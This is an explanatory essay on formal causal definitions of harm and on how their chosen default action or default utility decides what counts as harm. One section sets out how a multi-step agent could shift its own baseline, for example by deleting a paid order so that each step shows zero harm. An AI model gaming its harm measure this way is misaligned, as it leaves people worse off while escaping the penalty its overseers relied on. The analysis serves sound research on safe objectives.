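# How formal definitions of harm choose a default action, and whether an agent can manipulate that choice

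## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Much of the philosophical debate about harm starts from the view that to harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Medical ethics, tort law and John Stuart Mill's harm principle all rely on a notion of harm, mostly without defining it. In 2022 two groups of researchers used the mathematics of causal modelling to define harm formally, so that software which recommends a drug dose or steers a car could weigh the harm it might do. Part of the demand for a definition came from lawmakers. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) points out that the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had told the Commission the word needed a definition. Harm has proved difficult to define, and the paper quotes the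 philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

The words "than they would otherwise have been" cause much of the trouble. Measuring harm requires a baseline to compare against, and the 2022 definitions leave the choice of baseline to the person who applies them. An agent that can influence the baseline may therefore be able to stop its conduct from counting as harm without changing how it treats people.

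The simplest baseline, the person's condition just before the act, fails in a medical case from Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. A patient has a disease that makes him feel worse and worse, and his doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline. He is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the disease caused this and the treatment helped him. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who received a drug with patients who did not. For a single patient, the corresponding comparison is with how he would have fared over the same weeks without the treatment. Nobody can observe that outcome, so it has to come from a causal model.

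### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Take a seedling in a pot with no drainage hole, which a neighbour has agreed to look after for a week. Let R be 1 if it rains on the pot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters it, and S be 1 if the seedling survives. The seedling dries out with neither rain nor watering and drowns with both, so S = 1 when exactly one of R and W is 1, and S = 0 otherwise. The model has no equation for R, which is part of the context, the facts taken as given when someone judges the neighbour's action. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%.

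An intervention sets one variable from outside and lets the equations determine the rest. The intervention do(W = 1) sets W to 1, whatever the neighbour's habits or reasons. The seedling then survives if the week stays dry, which has a probability of 70%. Under do(W = 0), which sets W to 0, it survives only if it rains, which has a probability of 30%. Both probabilities are forecasts made before anyone knows the weather.

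A counterfactual is calculated in three steps: infer the context from what actually happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome. If the neighbour did not water and the seedling died, then in this model it did not rain. If we keep the weather the same and change W to 1, the seedling survives. The forecast gave watering a 70% chance of success, but it would certainly have worked for this seedling in this week.

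Whether someone harmed someone else is a question of this second kind, because it concerns a particular person and a particular outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain in *Counterfactual harm* that statistics about outcomes cannot settle such questions alone. No data set records how the same patient fared both with and without a treatment, so the comparison also requires the equations.

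### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers had arrived at the same comparison without equations, and they call it the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, formulate it as the claim that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, describes it as a main contender in the literature. Hanna (2015), who defends the account in *Harm*, says that an event harms a person if she does better in the most similar possible world where the event does not happen.

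The phrase "had the event not occurred" does not specify what the agent would have done instead. In Hanna's example, Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. On this account, the decision harms Robin only if Robin would otherwise have received the car. But without that decision, Batman might have dithered, forgotten the idea, or never had it, and Robin would have been no better off in any of those cases.

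Carlson and colleagues partly accept this reasoning. They object to the last possibility because it changes what came before the decision in order to remove the decision. They also attach a condition, which they illustrate with a case from Klocksiem. Clark wonders, for no particular reason, whether to give Jimmy a $50 bill, and decides not to. On the account, Jimmy is unharmed only if there is no such event as *Jimmy's not receiving the $50*. If such "negative" events exist, Jimmy would have been $50 richer without this one, so the account implies that it harmed him. By the same reasoning, Jimmy would be harmed even if he did receive the $50, because he did not receive $1,000.

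### The golf clubs

The standard test case comes from Bradley. In the version that Richens and colleagues use, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have been happy to have. Intuitively, she has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him.

In a causal model of this case, A is 1 if Alice gives Bob the clubs and 0 if she keeps them. Bob's utility, a number for how well off he is, is 1 with the clubs and 0 without. Alice keeps them, so Bob's utility is 0. If she had not kept them, it would have been 1. Bob would have been better off, so Alice has harmed him. Hanna's way of avoiding this conclusion for Batman does not work here, because the only alternative to keeping the clubs in this model is giving them to Bob.

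The problem gets worse when there are more options. In Beckers and colleagues' translation of the comparative account into causal models, an act harms a person if *some* alternative would have given that person higher utility. If Alice has a third option, giving Bob the clubs and a car, she harms him even by giving him just the clubs. She can avoid harming him only by choosing whatever is best for him among all the options in the model, so withholding any gift the model allows counts as harm.

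Hanna would disagree with part of this intuition. In Bradley's original, Batman has already bought the clubs for Robin when the Joker talks him out of giving them. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and since the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, Batman's change of mind must also harm Robin, at least a little. He suspects people resist this conclusion because they tend to reserve the word "harm" for acts they think are wrong or ill-meant. Hanna may be right about Batman, who had a definite plan and dropped it, but his view is much harder to accept as a general rule for a machine. If the harm of an act is the gap between what the person got and the best they could have got, then with one person and no uncertainty, minimising harm is the same as maximising that person's welfare, and a separate notion of harm adds nothing.

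Both 2022 groups specify the missing comparison themselves. Richens and colleagues choose a default action, or a default policy (a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet), and compare the person's outcome only with the outcome under that default. Beckers and colleagues choose a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Both methods give the intuitive answer about the golf clubs. If Alice's default action is to keep them, then keeping them matches the default and the harm is zero. If Bob's default utility is the well-being of a man without new golf clubs, he has not fallen below it.

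A small change to the story can reverse the answer. Richens and colleagues turn Alice into a clerk in a golf shop where Bob has paid in advance. Her default action is now to hand over the clubs, so failing to do so causes a harm of 1. Beckers and colleagues make Robin a longtime caddy who has received a new set at the start of every season, which raises his default utility to that of having one. The default is the only difference between these stories, which share the same utilities and the same equation linking the gift to the outcome.

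Neither group gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, much as a researcher must decide which control treatment to compare a new drug with. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it. Both groups regard this freedom as a strength of their definitions. The clerk and caddy examples support this view, since a single fixed default would give the wrong answer in one case of each pair. Philosophers have also had difficulty finding one correct baseline. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, call various well-known attempts "seriously problematic". They argue that Immerman's proposal, to compare with the case in which the agent does nothing to the person, fails when an agent performs several actions at once.

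### A badly chosen default and a manipulable one

Whoever applies the definition is free to choose the default, and so can choose a bad one. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), objects to measuring medical harm against no treatment at all, because doctors who treated nobody would then harm nobody. The person applying the definition made that mistake, and the doctors did nothing to cause it. Choosing a better default, such as the standard treatment for the disease, fixes the problem.

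A different problem arises when the default is sensible but the agent changes it. In the golf shop example, suppose a consumer body judges the clerk by what a paying customer of that shop can normally expect, which seems fair. Customers normally get their clubs the same day. The clerk then starts making everyone wait a month, and continues for a year, until the complaints die down and a month is the normal wait. Bob now pays, waits a month, and has suffered no harm by the consumer body's unchanged standard. The consumer body did not choose the wrong rule, but the rule depends on the shop's normal wait, which the clerk controls.

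A default is *manipulable* when its content or its value depends on something the agent can influence. The clerk changed the default's content, which was the level of service that counts as normal. An agent can also change a default's value without changing its content. If the shop's default action is to refund the customer, it can remain so after the clerk empties the till, but it is then worth nothing to Bob. The distinction matters even for defaults that seem fixed. Richens and colleagues apply their definition to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and compare each dose with a dose of zero. Earlier prescriptions cannot change what a zero dose is, but in principle they could change how a patient fares on it.

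A default can be manipulable even if no one has manipulated it, and an agent can shift one by accident, but some agents would have a motive to do so. Richens and colleagues describe a harm-averse agent, whose objective subtracts a penalty for the harm it causes. If such an agent plans over several steps and its objective includes the later penalties, lowering the default reduces the penalty, just as behaving better would.

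This is easy to miss in the formal work, which mostly considers one decision at a time. Richens and colleagues allow the default action to vary with the context, and Beckers and colleagues remark in a footnote to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the default utility should strictly be a function of the context too. This dependence on context causes no problem within a single decision. In the models of Richens and colleagues, the context consists by definition of things the present action cannot affect. But an earlier action can affect them, so an agent that acts more than once can influence the context for its own later decisions.

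The question is therefore whether an agent can, without treating anyone better, shift a reasonably chosen default so that conduct which would have counted as harm no longer does. Examples in these papers, devised for other purposes, suggest four ways to do this. First, an agent can lower expectations. Beckers and colleagues think it reasonable to set a lower default for a patient who has got used to a medicine that keeps him stable without curing him. Second, it can remove the better options before the decision comes. It would then be in the position of a diner in the same paper, who does the waiter no harm by tipping $5 because she has only $5 in her wallet. Third, it can exploit the moment at which the comparison starts. Immerman observes that a man who poisons a drink and then knocks the glass out of his victim's hand has benefited the victim by the second act. Fourth, it can make its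 own alternative worse. This works under the plain comparative account, on which someone does no harm by choking his victim if he would otherwise have dismembered him.

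## Definitions that name a default action

Richens and colleagues base their definition on the counterfactual comparative account and specify a default action as the alternative. The rest is standard causal modelling, so whether the definition gives a sensible answer in a particular case depends heavily on the default.

### The harm formula

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. Let U be the utility of the person affected, and let ā (read "a-bar") be the default action. Y(ā) stands for the outcome that would have followed if the agent had taken the default. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the harm is

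h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced.

The probability in this formula is the counterfactual probability that y′ would have happened under the default, given what the agent did and what actually happened. It comes from the three-step calculation described earlier. The second factor is how much better off the person would have been with y′ than she is with y. The "max" turns negative values into zero, so cases in which the default would have turned out worse add nothing to the harm. They count towards a separate quantity, the benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

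To apply the formula to the seedling, let the default be watering, and let the owner's utility be 1 if the seedling survives and 0 if it dies. If the neighbour did not water and the seedling died, the harm is 1, because watering would have saved it. Before the week begins, nobody knows the weather, so the *expected* harm of not watering is an average over dry and rainy weeks, weighted by their probabilities. Not watering causes a harm of 1 in a dry week, which has a probability of 70%, and no harm in a rainy week, so the expected harm is 0.7. The expected benefit is 0.3, because watering would have drowned the seedling in a rainy week.

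### Weighing harm against benefit

In this example, the benefit minus the harm is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The seedling's chance of survival without watering (0.3) minus its chance with watering (0.7) is also −0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the expected utility of the action minus the expected utility of the default. If g is the gap between the two utilities, then max{0, g} − max{0, −g} = g, so subtracting expected harm from expected benefit leaves the average gap.

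An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no particular aversion to harm. If one drug brings 5 more units of expected benefit than another and also 5 more units of expected harm, the agent is indifferent between them. To change this, the paper replaces the utility U with a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent is. By the theorem, the expected value of this objective is the expected utility of the default, plus the expected benefit, minus (1 + λ) times the expected harm. An agent with λ = 3 accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 4 extra units of expected benefit.

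Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In one example, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade does not reduce variance, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough. The harm-averse assistant multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 12 and makes the trade when λ is higher. It does not try to protect Alice from market losses that she would have suffered anyway.

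The result depends on the default. Alice did not know the clever trade was possible. If someone decided that a competent assistant routinely makes such trades, the trade would become the default, and an assistant that left her investment alone would harm her by $10.

The paper's main application is a model of aripiprazole that predicts how far a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, with parameters from a meta-analysis of clinical trials. Patients respond differently, so some do worse on a given dose than they would have done on none, and this shortfall is the harm. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, a small gain in average effect brings a large increase in harm, and a lower dose can cut the harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. These figures measure harm against a dose of zero. Measuring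 the harm of a new dose against a patient's present dose would need a different calculation.

### Two treatments and three defaults

Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. They argue that doctors would still prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died without it too.

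To calculate the harm, the paper gives each patient three independent hidden traits. Half are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of an option is the share of patients who die under it but would have survived under the default. If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the total.

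The first row of the table below shows the harms of the two treatments as given in the paper. The other figures are not in the paper but follow from the same three traits.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 1 is the default, for instance, withholding treatment harms patients who are neither robust nor resistant, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The diagonal entries are zero in any model, because no one can do worse under an action than under that same action. Richens and colleagues stress that these zeros mean only that an action causes no harm compared with itself, not that the default is harmless.

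The zero can change which treatment a harm-averse agent prescribes. Both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent's choice depends on the harm penalty. The agent prescribes treatment 1 if its default is no treatment or treatment 1. If its default is treatment 2, it prescribes treatment 2 however small λ is, even though that drug kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. Taking the highest figure in each column would remove the need to choose a default, but it gives 0.16 for both treatments and so erases the difference the example was meant to show. The paper discusses a rule of this kind and concludes that it is undesirable in all of its examples.

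The figures also depend on the assumption that the traits are independent. A trial would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of those on treatment 2 survive, but not how many of the allergic patients were also robust. The harm from treatment 2 compared with no treatment would be zero if none were and 0.20 if all were. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest value for harm the data allow, so that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume a correlation between the two outcomes and recommend varying it to see whether the conclusions hold.

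Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, object to the whole approach because, when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by counterfactual criteria will in general let more people die than one chosen by outcomes alone. Suppose we change the example so that treatment 2 kills only 15% of patients and 85% survive. Its expected harm compared with no treatment is now 0.075, and an agent with λ above two thirds still prefers treatment 1, under which five more patients per hundred die. Defenders can reply that many doctors would make the same choice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) partly supports them by proving that such preferences can be coherent, but it leaves the choice of utilities to the decision-maker. Coherence does not help with choosing the default, since an agent can be coherent with any row of the table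 as its default.

### Who supplies the default

*Counterfactual harm* states in an appendix that it has no general method for determining the default action. It describes harm as the answer to a "harm query", which the person asking must specify by supplying a causal model, a utility function and a default action or policy. The person may also restrict the query to certain causal paths from the action to the outcome. Later work has kept this structure. For example, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision supplied as an input.

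The appendix gives examples based on the two treatments, but no method for choosing the default. In these examples, either a person's duties or the wording of a question suggests the default. The harm figures below are again calculated from the three traits.

- A patient receives treatment 1 and dies. People who ask whether the treatment harmed him usually have a placebo or no treatment in mind. He would have died without it too, so the harm is 0.
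- Guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives the patient nothing and he dies. Here the default is the treatment the doctor should have given. The patient's death shows that he was not robust, and treatment 1 would have saved him with a probability of 60%, so the harm is 0.6.
- Guidelines require treatment 2, a doctor gives it, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Comparing the treatment with itself would give a harm of 0. The authors take the question to be about the drug itself, so they use no treatment as the default. The patient had a 50% chance of being robust, and the harm is 0.5.
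- A bystander with no duty of care does nothing, and the patient dies. The default is to do nothing, so the harm is 0, although the authors add that the bystander may still deserve blame.

These answers are reasonable, but they do not follow from a common rule. The guideline sets the default only when the doctor ignores it. The negligent doctor and the bystander do the same thing to the same kind of patient with the same result, and the only difference is the doctor's duty, which raises the harm from 0 to 0.6. Duty also sets the clerk's default in the golf shop, which is to hand over the clubs because Bob has paid for them. A person judging one case can consider such facts as they come up, but software that makes thousands of decisions needs a rule, written in advance, that determines the default from the facts of each case.

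One obvious rule is to use the current standard of care, and to update it whenever something better comes along. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show how this can go wrong. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a complete cure without side effects):

- Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest stay at rank 4, with latent disease.
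- Strong antibiotics leave half the patients at rank 2, with extensively drug-resistant disease, and half at rank 5, cured but with side effects.
- Weak antibiotics leave five sixths at rank 3, with a less resistant form, and one sixth at rank 6.

Suppose a clinic adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients gain from it as lose. It would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, make those its new standard, and then move to weak antibiotics. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment, so the clinic ends up with a treatment it would have rejected at the start under the same rule.

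The harm-penalised objective avoids this problem because it accounts for the size of each loss. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, and only the current default has zero harm, so a harm-averse agent keeps that default. More generally, such an agent leaves its default only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the harm. A patient's loss between the first default and the last cannot exceed the sum of the losses at each step, so if every switch in a series passes this test, a direct switch from the first default to the last passes it too. This assumes that the patients and the causal model stay the same. A more serious difficulty arises when the agent's own actions change them.

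### When earlier actions change the context

The harm formula uses the same context x for the actual world and the imagined one where the agent takes the default action. This is safe for a single action because the context, by definition, contains only what that action cannot affect.

Richens and colleagues also sketch a version for agents that act repeatedly, such as a program that adjusts a patient's treatment for depression over time. At each step the program receives a reward, which represents the patient's utility. From this it subtracts λ times the harm done at that step, and it adds the discounted value of what it expects later. The patient's current state, s, serves as the context, and a standard treatment rule, ā(s), gives the default for that state. The harm at each step is the gap between the reward the program obtained and the reward the default would have brought from the same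 state, which the program's earlier actions helped to produce.

The golf shop shows how this can hide harm. Suppose the shop's default is to hand over clubs to anyone with a paid order on the computer, and to keep them otherwise. On Monday night the clerk deletes Bob's order. Bob loses nothing that night, so the harm on Monday is 0. On Tuesday Bob comes in, but the computer has no record of a paid order, so the default is to keep the clubs. The clerk keeps them, and the harm on Tuesday is also 0. The total harm is 0 even though Bob has paid for clubs he will never get. If the shop instead treats Monday and Tuesday as a single action, and compares it with leaving the order alone and handing over the clubs, the harm is 1.

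Deleting the order still lowers Bob's reward on Tuesday, so an agent that cares about his total reward has that reason not to do it. But the agent no longer incurs the additional penalty, λh, which was supposed to make it more reluctant to harm people than to pass up a benefit. With a large λ, that penalty was most of the agent's reason to treat Bob properly.

An agent can also make the default action's outcome worse without changing which action is the default. For example, if the default is a dose of zero and earlier prescriptions have made it dangerous to stop the drug, the same dose would look less harmful after a year of treatment than on the first day. The aripiprazole model cannot represent this because it has no variable for earlier doses.

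Li and colleagues use the same structure in more recent work. They train a program on records of repeated treatment and penalise it at each step for the probability that a patient, given their current state, does worse than under a reference action. Either the designers fix the reference action in advance or a baseline policy determines it. In their opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication, twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the cases. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. All four patients reach the same second state whichever treatment they receive first, so the first choice cannot distort the later comparison. The general method does not guarantee this, because the next state may depend on the action. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm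 rate, but it only limits harm relative to the reference action in whatever states the patients have reached.

### What "never strictly harmful" means

Richens and colleagues also prove results that are meant to hold in any environment. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action would have given at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. In the two-treatment example, with no treatment as the default, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many patients and harms none.

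Their most ambitious theorem concerns objectives that depend only on the action, the context and the outcome, which in their view covers all standard machine learning. For any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent pursuing it may choose a strictly harmful action, even after retraining in the new environment. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, none of them so good or bad in itself that the outcome makes no difference. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics in which different people do well under each action, much as treatment 2's harm could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.20 with the same trial results. Such an objective ranks the actions identically in each environment. The ranking by harm differs between environments, so the objective's ranking must conflict with it in at least one.

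The harm-penalised objective avoids this weakness. An agent that maximises the expected value of U − λh, with λ above zero, never chooses a strictly harmful action, whatever the utility function, environment or default action. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would also have a higher expected value of U − λh, so the agent would choose it instead. To calculate h, however, the agent needs an accurate causal model of the environment.

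The theorem permits harm that comes with enough benefit. If treatment 1 were unavailable and the default were no treatment, an agent with λ below 3 would prescribe treatment 2. Out of every ten patients, it would expect the treatment to kill one who would otherwise have lived, but it would accept this harm because it would also expect the treatment to save four who would otherwise have died.

The theorem's holding for every default is also limited, because whichever default someone chooses determines both the harm the agent tries to avoid and the harm used to evaluate it. An agent whose default is treatment 2 prescribes treatment 2. By that default, treatment 1 is strictly harmful, since it saves no more patients and has an expected harm of 0.16. An agent whose default is to give no treatment prescribes treatment 1. Both agents satisfy the theorem because each avoids strict harm by its own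 default, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one default to the other.

The same limitation applies when the agent can change the default. Harm cannot fall below zero, so an action with zero harm cannot be strictly harmful, whatever the alternatives. If the shop judges each action by that day's default, the clerk's deletion on Monday and her refusal on Tuesday both have zero harm, so neither is strictly harmful, even though Bob still has no clubs.

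## Definitions that name a default level of well-being

The default can also be a level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues take an ordinary causal model and add a variable O for the outcome, a utility function u for how good each outcome is for the person affected, and a number d, the default utility. An action can harm the person only if it leaves them with utility below d. This definition doesn't require a default action, but someone still has to set d by deciding what level of well-being the person could expect.

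### Three conditions

Suppose an agent does x and outcome o follows. The action harms the person if some alternative action x′ and outcome o′ meet conditions H1 and H2 below. If H3 also holds, the harm is "strict".

- H1: u(o) < d. The person ends up below the default utility.
- H2: doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The action gave the person this outcome instead of a better one.
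- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed x′. The alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

H2 closely follows a definition by the philosopher Bontly. Beckers and colleagues added H1, so keeping the golf clubs does not count as harming Bob even though it satisfies H2.

H1 would not work alone either. For some diseases, surgery can bring only temporary relief, and a failed operation kills the patient. If the default utility is that of a healthy person, the patient is below it even after a successful operation. But the surgeon has not harmed him, and H2 gives this answer because nothing she could have done would have left him better off.

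H3 matters when every alternative is worse. For example, a self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a more serious collision may harm its driver but does not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues expect such cases to be rare and leave H3 out when they measure how much harm an action does.

### The test of causation

Under the "but-for" test, the simplest test of causation, x caused o if o would not have happened without x. The test fails when a second cause would have produced o in the absence of x. In an example from Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the heart attack did not cause his death on the but-for test, and it did not harm him on the counterfactual comparative account.

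H2 therefore uses a more elaborate test, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which Beckers and colleagues adapt to compare one action with another. It has three steps:

1. Check that x and o both happened.
2. Pick any set of other variables in the model and hold them at the values they actually had. Then change x to x′ and recompute the outcome. The action passes if at least one such set gives o′.
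3. If x combines several events, check that no smaller part of it would pass without the rest.

The set in step 2 may be empty, which gives the but-for test.

For Batman, let S be 1 if he dies of the heart attack and K be 1 if the cannonball kills him. The cannonball kills him only if the heart attack has not already done so, so in fact S = 1 and K = 0. If we remove the heart attack, S becomes 0, K becomes 1, and Batman still dies. But step 2 allows us to hold K at its actual value of 0 when we remove the heart attack. Both variables are then 0, and Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it also harmed him if the default utility is that of being alive.

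### How much harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, which they expanded in 2026, Beckers and colleagues turn this yes-or-no definition into a quantity. Compared with a better outcome o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the harm of the action is the largest value of this expression over all the alternatives and outcomes that pass the test of causation. If none passes, the harm is zero.

Suppose a patient's default utility is 0.8 and a treatment leaves him at 0.3. If the only other treatment would have left him at 0.5, the harm is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The doctor could not have raised him to 0.8, so the remaining 0.3 of the shortfall does not count as harm. If a third treatment would have left him at 0.9, the harm is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, because utility above the default does not count.

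The formula measures how far the person's utility, u(o), falls below the default utility or the utility of the best available alternative, whichever is lower. An agent can reduce the harm by treating the person better, which raises u(o). It can also reduce the harm to zero by lowering either the default or the best alternative to the person's current level.

When the context is uncertain, the natural measure is expected harm, which multiplies the harm in each context by its probability and adds up the results. Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes gives the wrong answer. They imagine a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the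 lower speed, so minimising harm means driving slowly. In their example, though, most people want the faster car even after hearing the figures. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues allow a weighting function that can treat very small probabilities as zero. The person applying the definition then has to choose this function as well as the default, and Richens and colleagues object that it is not clear how to do so systematically.

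*Quantifying Harm* also replaces the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. An outcome below d_h can be a harm, an outcome above d_b can be a benefit, and anything in between is neither. For example, guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift costing between $15 and $20. A guest who brings a cheaper gift or none harms the child, while one who spends more than $20 benefits the child. The formula for harm stays the same, with d_h as the default.

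Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. This equality fails when the default is an interval. Suppose for simplicity that a gift's utility is its price in dollars and the interval runs from $15 to $20. Replacing a $14 gift with a $21 one raises the child's utility by 7, but it removes a harm of 1 and adds a benefit of 1, because the $5 between the two limits counts as neither. This fits the way people think about presents, but it also means that an agent can replace a child's $20 gift with a $15 one without causing any harm under the interval definition.

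### The two treatments again

The two definitions give different figures for the treatments in the previous section, although both rank treatment 1 as less harmful. Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default action and find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues put the figures at 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They set the default utility at that of a cured patient, which they think reasonable when such effective treatments exist. They also compare each treatment with every other option and use the Halpern-Pearl test instead of the but-for test.

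Only the last row of the table below comes from their paper. The other rows, calculated from the same three patient traits, show the effect of each change.

| Default utility | Options compared | Test of causation | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome without treatment | All | Halpern-Pearl | 0% | 10% |
| Cured | No treatment only | But-for | 0% | 10% |
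| Cured | All | But-for | 16% | 16% |
| Cured | All | Halpern-Pearl | 16% | 20% |

If the default utility is what the patient would have had without treatment, the figures stay at 0% and 10% even with the stronger test, because patients who would have died untreated cannot end up below that default. Raising the default to "cured" also leaves the figures unchanged if the only but-for comparison is with no treatment. The figure for treatment 1 rises to 16% only when the default is "cured" and treatment 2 is among the alternatives, because 16% of patients die under treatment 1 but would have survived under treatment 2.

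The Halpern-Pearl test adds the last four percentage points to treatment 2's harm rate. These points come from patients who would die under any option because they are not robust, treatment 1 does not work on them, and they are allergic to treatment 2. If they receive treatment 2, the drug kills them before the disease can, much as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could, so Beckers and colleagues count these deaths as harm. If they receive treatment 1, the disease kills them, and Beckers and colleagues argue that there is no event we could hold fixed to get a different outcome.

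That last step depends on the causal model, which the paper does not write out. Suppose the model includes a variable for a fatal allergic reaction, and treatment 2 cures everyone who does not have one. A patient on treatment 1 has had no such reaction, so if we hold that fact fixed and switch him to treatment 2, he survives. Treatment 1 would then count as a cause of his death, and both treatments would harm 20% of patients. Whether the stronger test removes the difference between the treatments therefore depends on which events the modeller includes.

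### The dispute with Richens and colleagues

Beckers and colleagues object most strongly to using no treatment as the default action, because under that default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody. They add that no treatment would be better than treatment 2, although this follows only for someone strongly averse to harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a badly chosen default utility leads to similar counterexamples. For instance, if the default were the utility of a dead patient, no death could count as harm.

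Another objection to using any default action is that an agent that performs it can never count as causing harm, even by accident. Beckers and colleagues think that a doctor clearly harms a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to the medicine she gives him, even if she followed the guidelines that set the default. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

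In such a case, Richens and colleagues would compare the medicine with no treatment. They argue that Beckers and colleagues make a stronger assumption, because Beckers and colleagues' definition counts any action as harmless if it leaves a person at or above the default utility.

They illustrate the problem with a theft. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K, then a colleague, Eve, takes pity on him and gives him $K, so he has $1 again. If Bob's default utility is the utility of having $1, he has not fallen below it, so H1 fails and Alice has not harmed him under the definition. Richens and colleagues think she has harmed him, and that Eve's kindness should not cancel the harm.

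A higher default would give a harm of K, but it would have to depend on the size of the theft. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob has $(1 + K). The formula then gives a harm of min(d, 1 + K) − 1, which equals K only if d is at least 1 + K. If Alice steals $100, Bob must be entitled to expect at least $101, and if she steals $1,000, at least $1,001. He never had that much money, and the default should not depend on how much Alice chose to steal. If the definition uses a default action instead, Alice's default is to steal nothing, and the harm is K if we leave out the effect of her theft on Eve's behaviour.

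A defender of default utilities could measure Bob's position just before Eve's gift arrives. He is then K dollars below a default of $1, so the harm is K. This gives the right answer, but someone has to decide when to measure the outcome. Alternatively, the defender could accept that Bob was wronged but not harmed. That view is reasonable, but it would be a poor basis for deterring theft when someone else makes up the victim's loss.

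A related difficulty is that a default utility belongs to the person affected, so it applies to everyone whose actions contributed to the outcome. In a variation on the golf clubs example, Alice has no duty to give Bob her clubs and keeps them. She doesn't know that Eve wants to rob Bob and would not dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But Alice's decision also left him below that default, and he would have been better off if she had given him a club, so by the same definition she harmed him too. Richens and colleagues avoid this conclusion by giving each agent a separate default action, which for Alice is keeping her clubs.

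The drowning soldier case concerns the test of causation. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help if he can. Two enemy snipers are watching the river. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer decides not to swim out, and the second sniper kills the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer decided.

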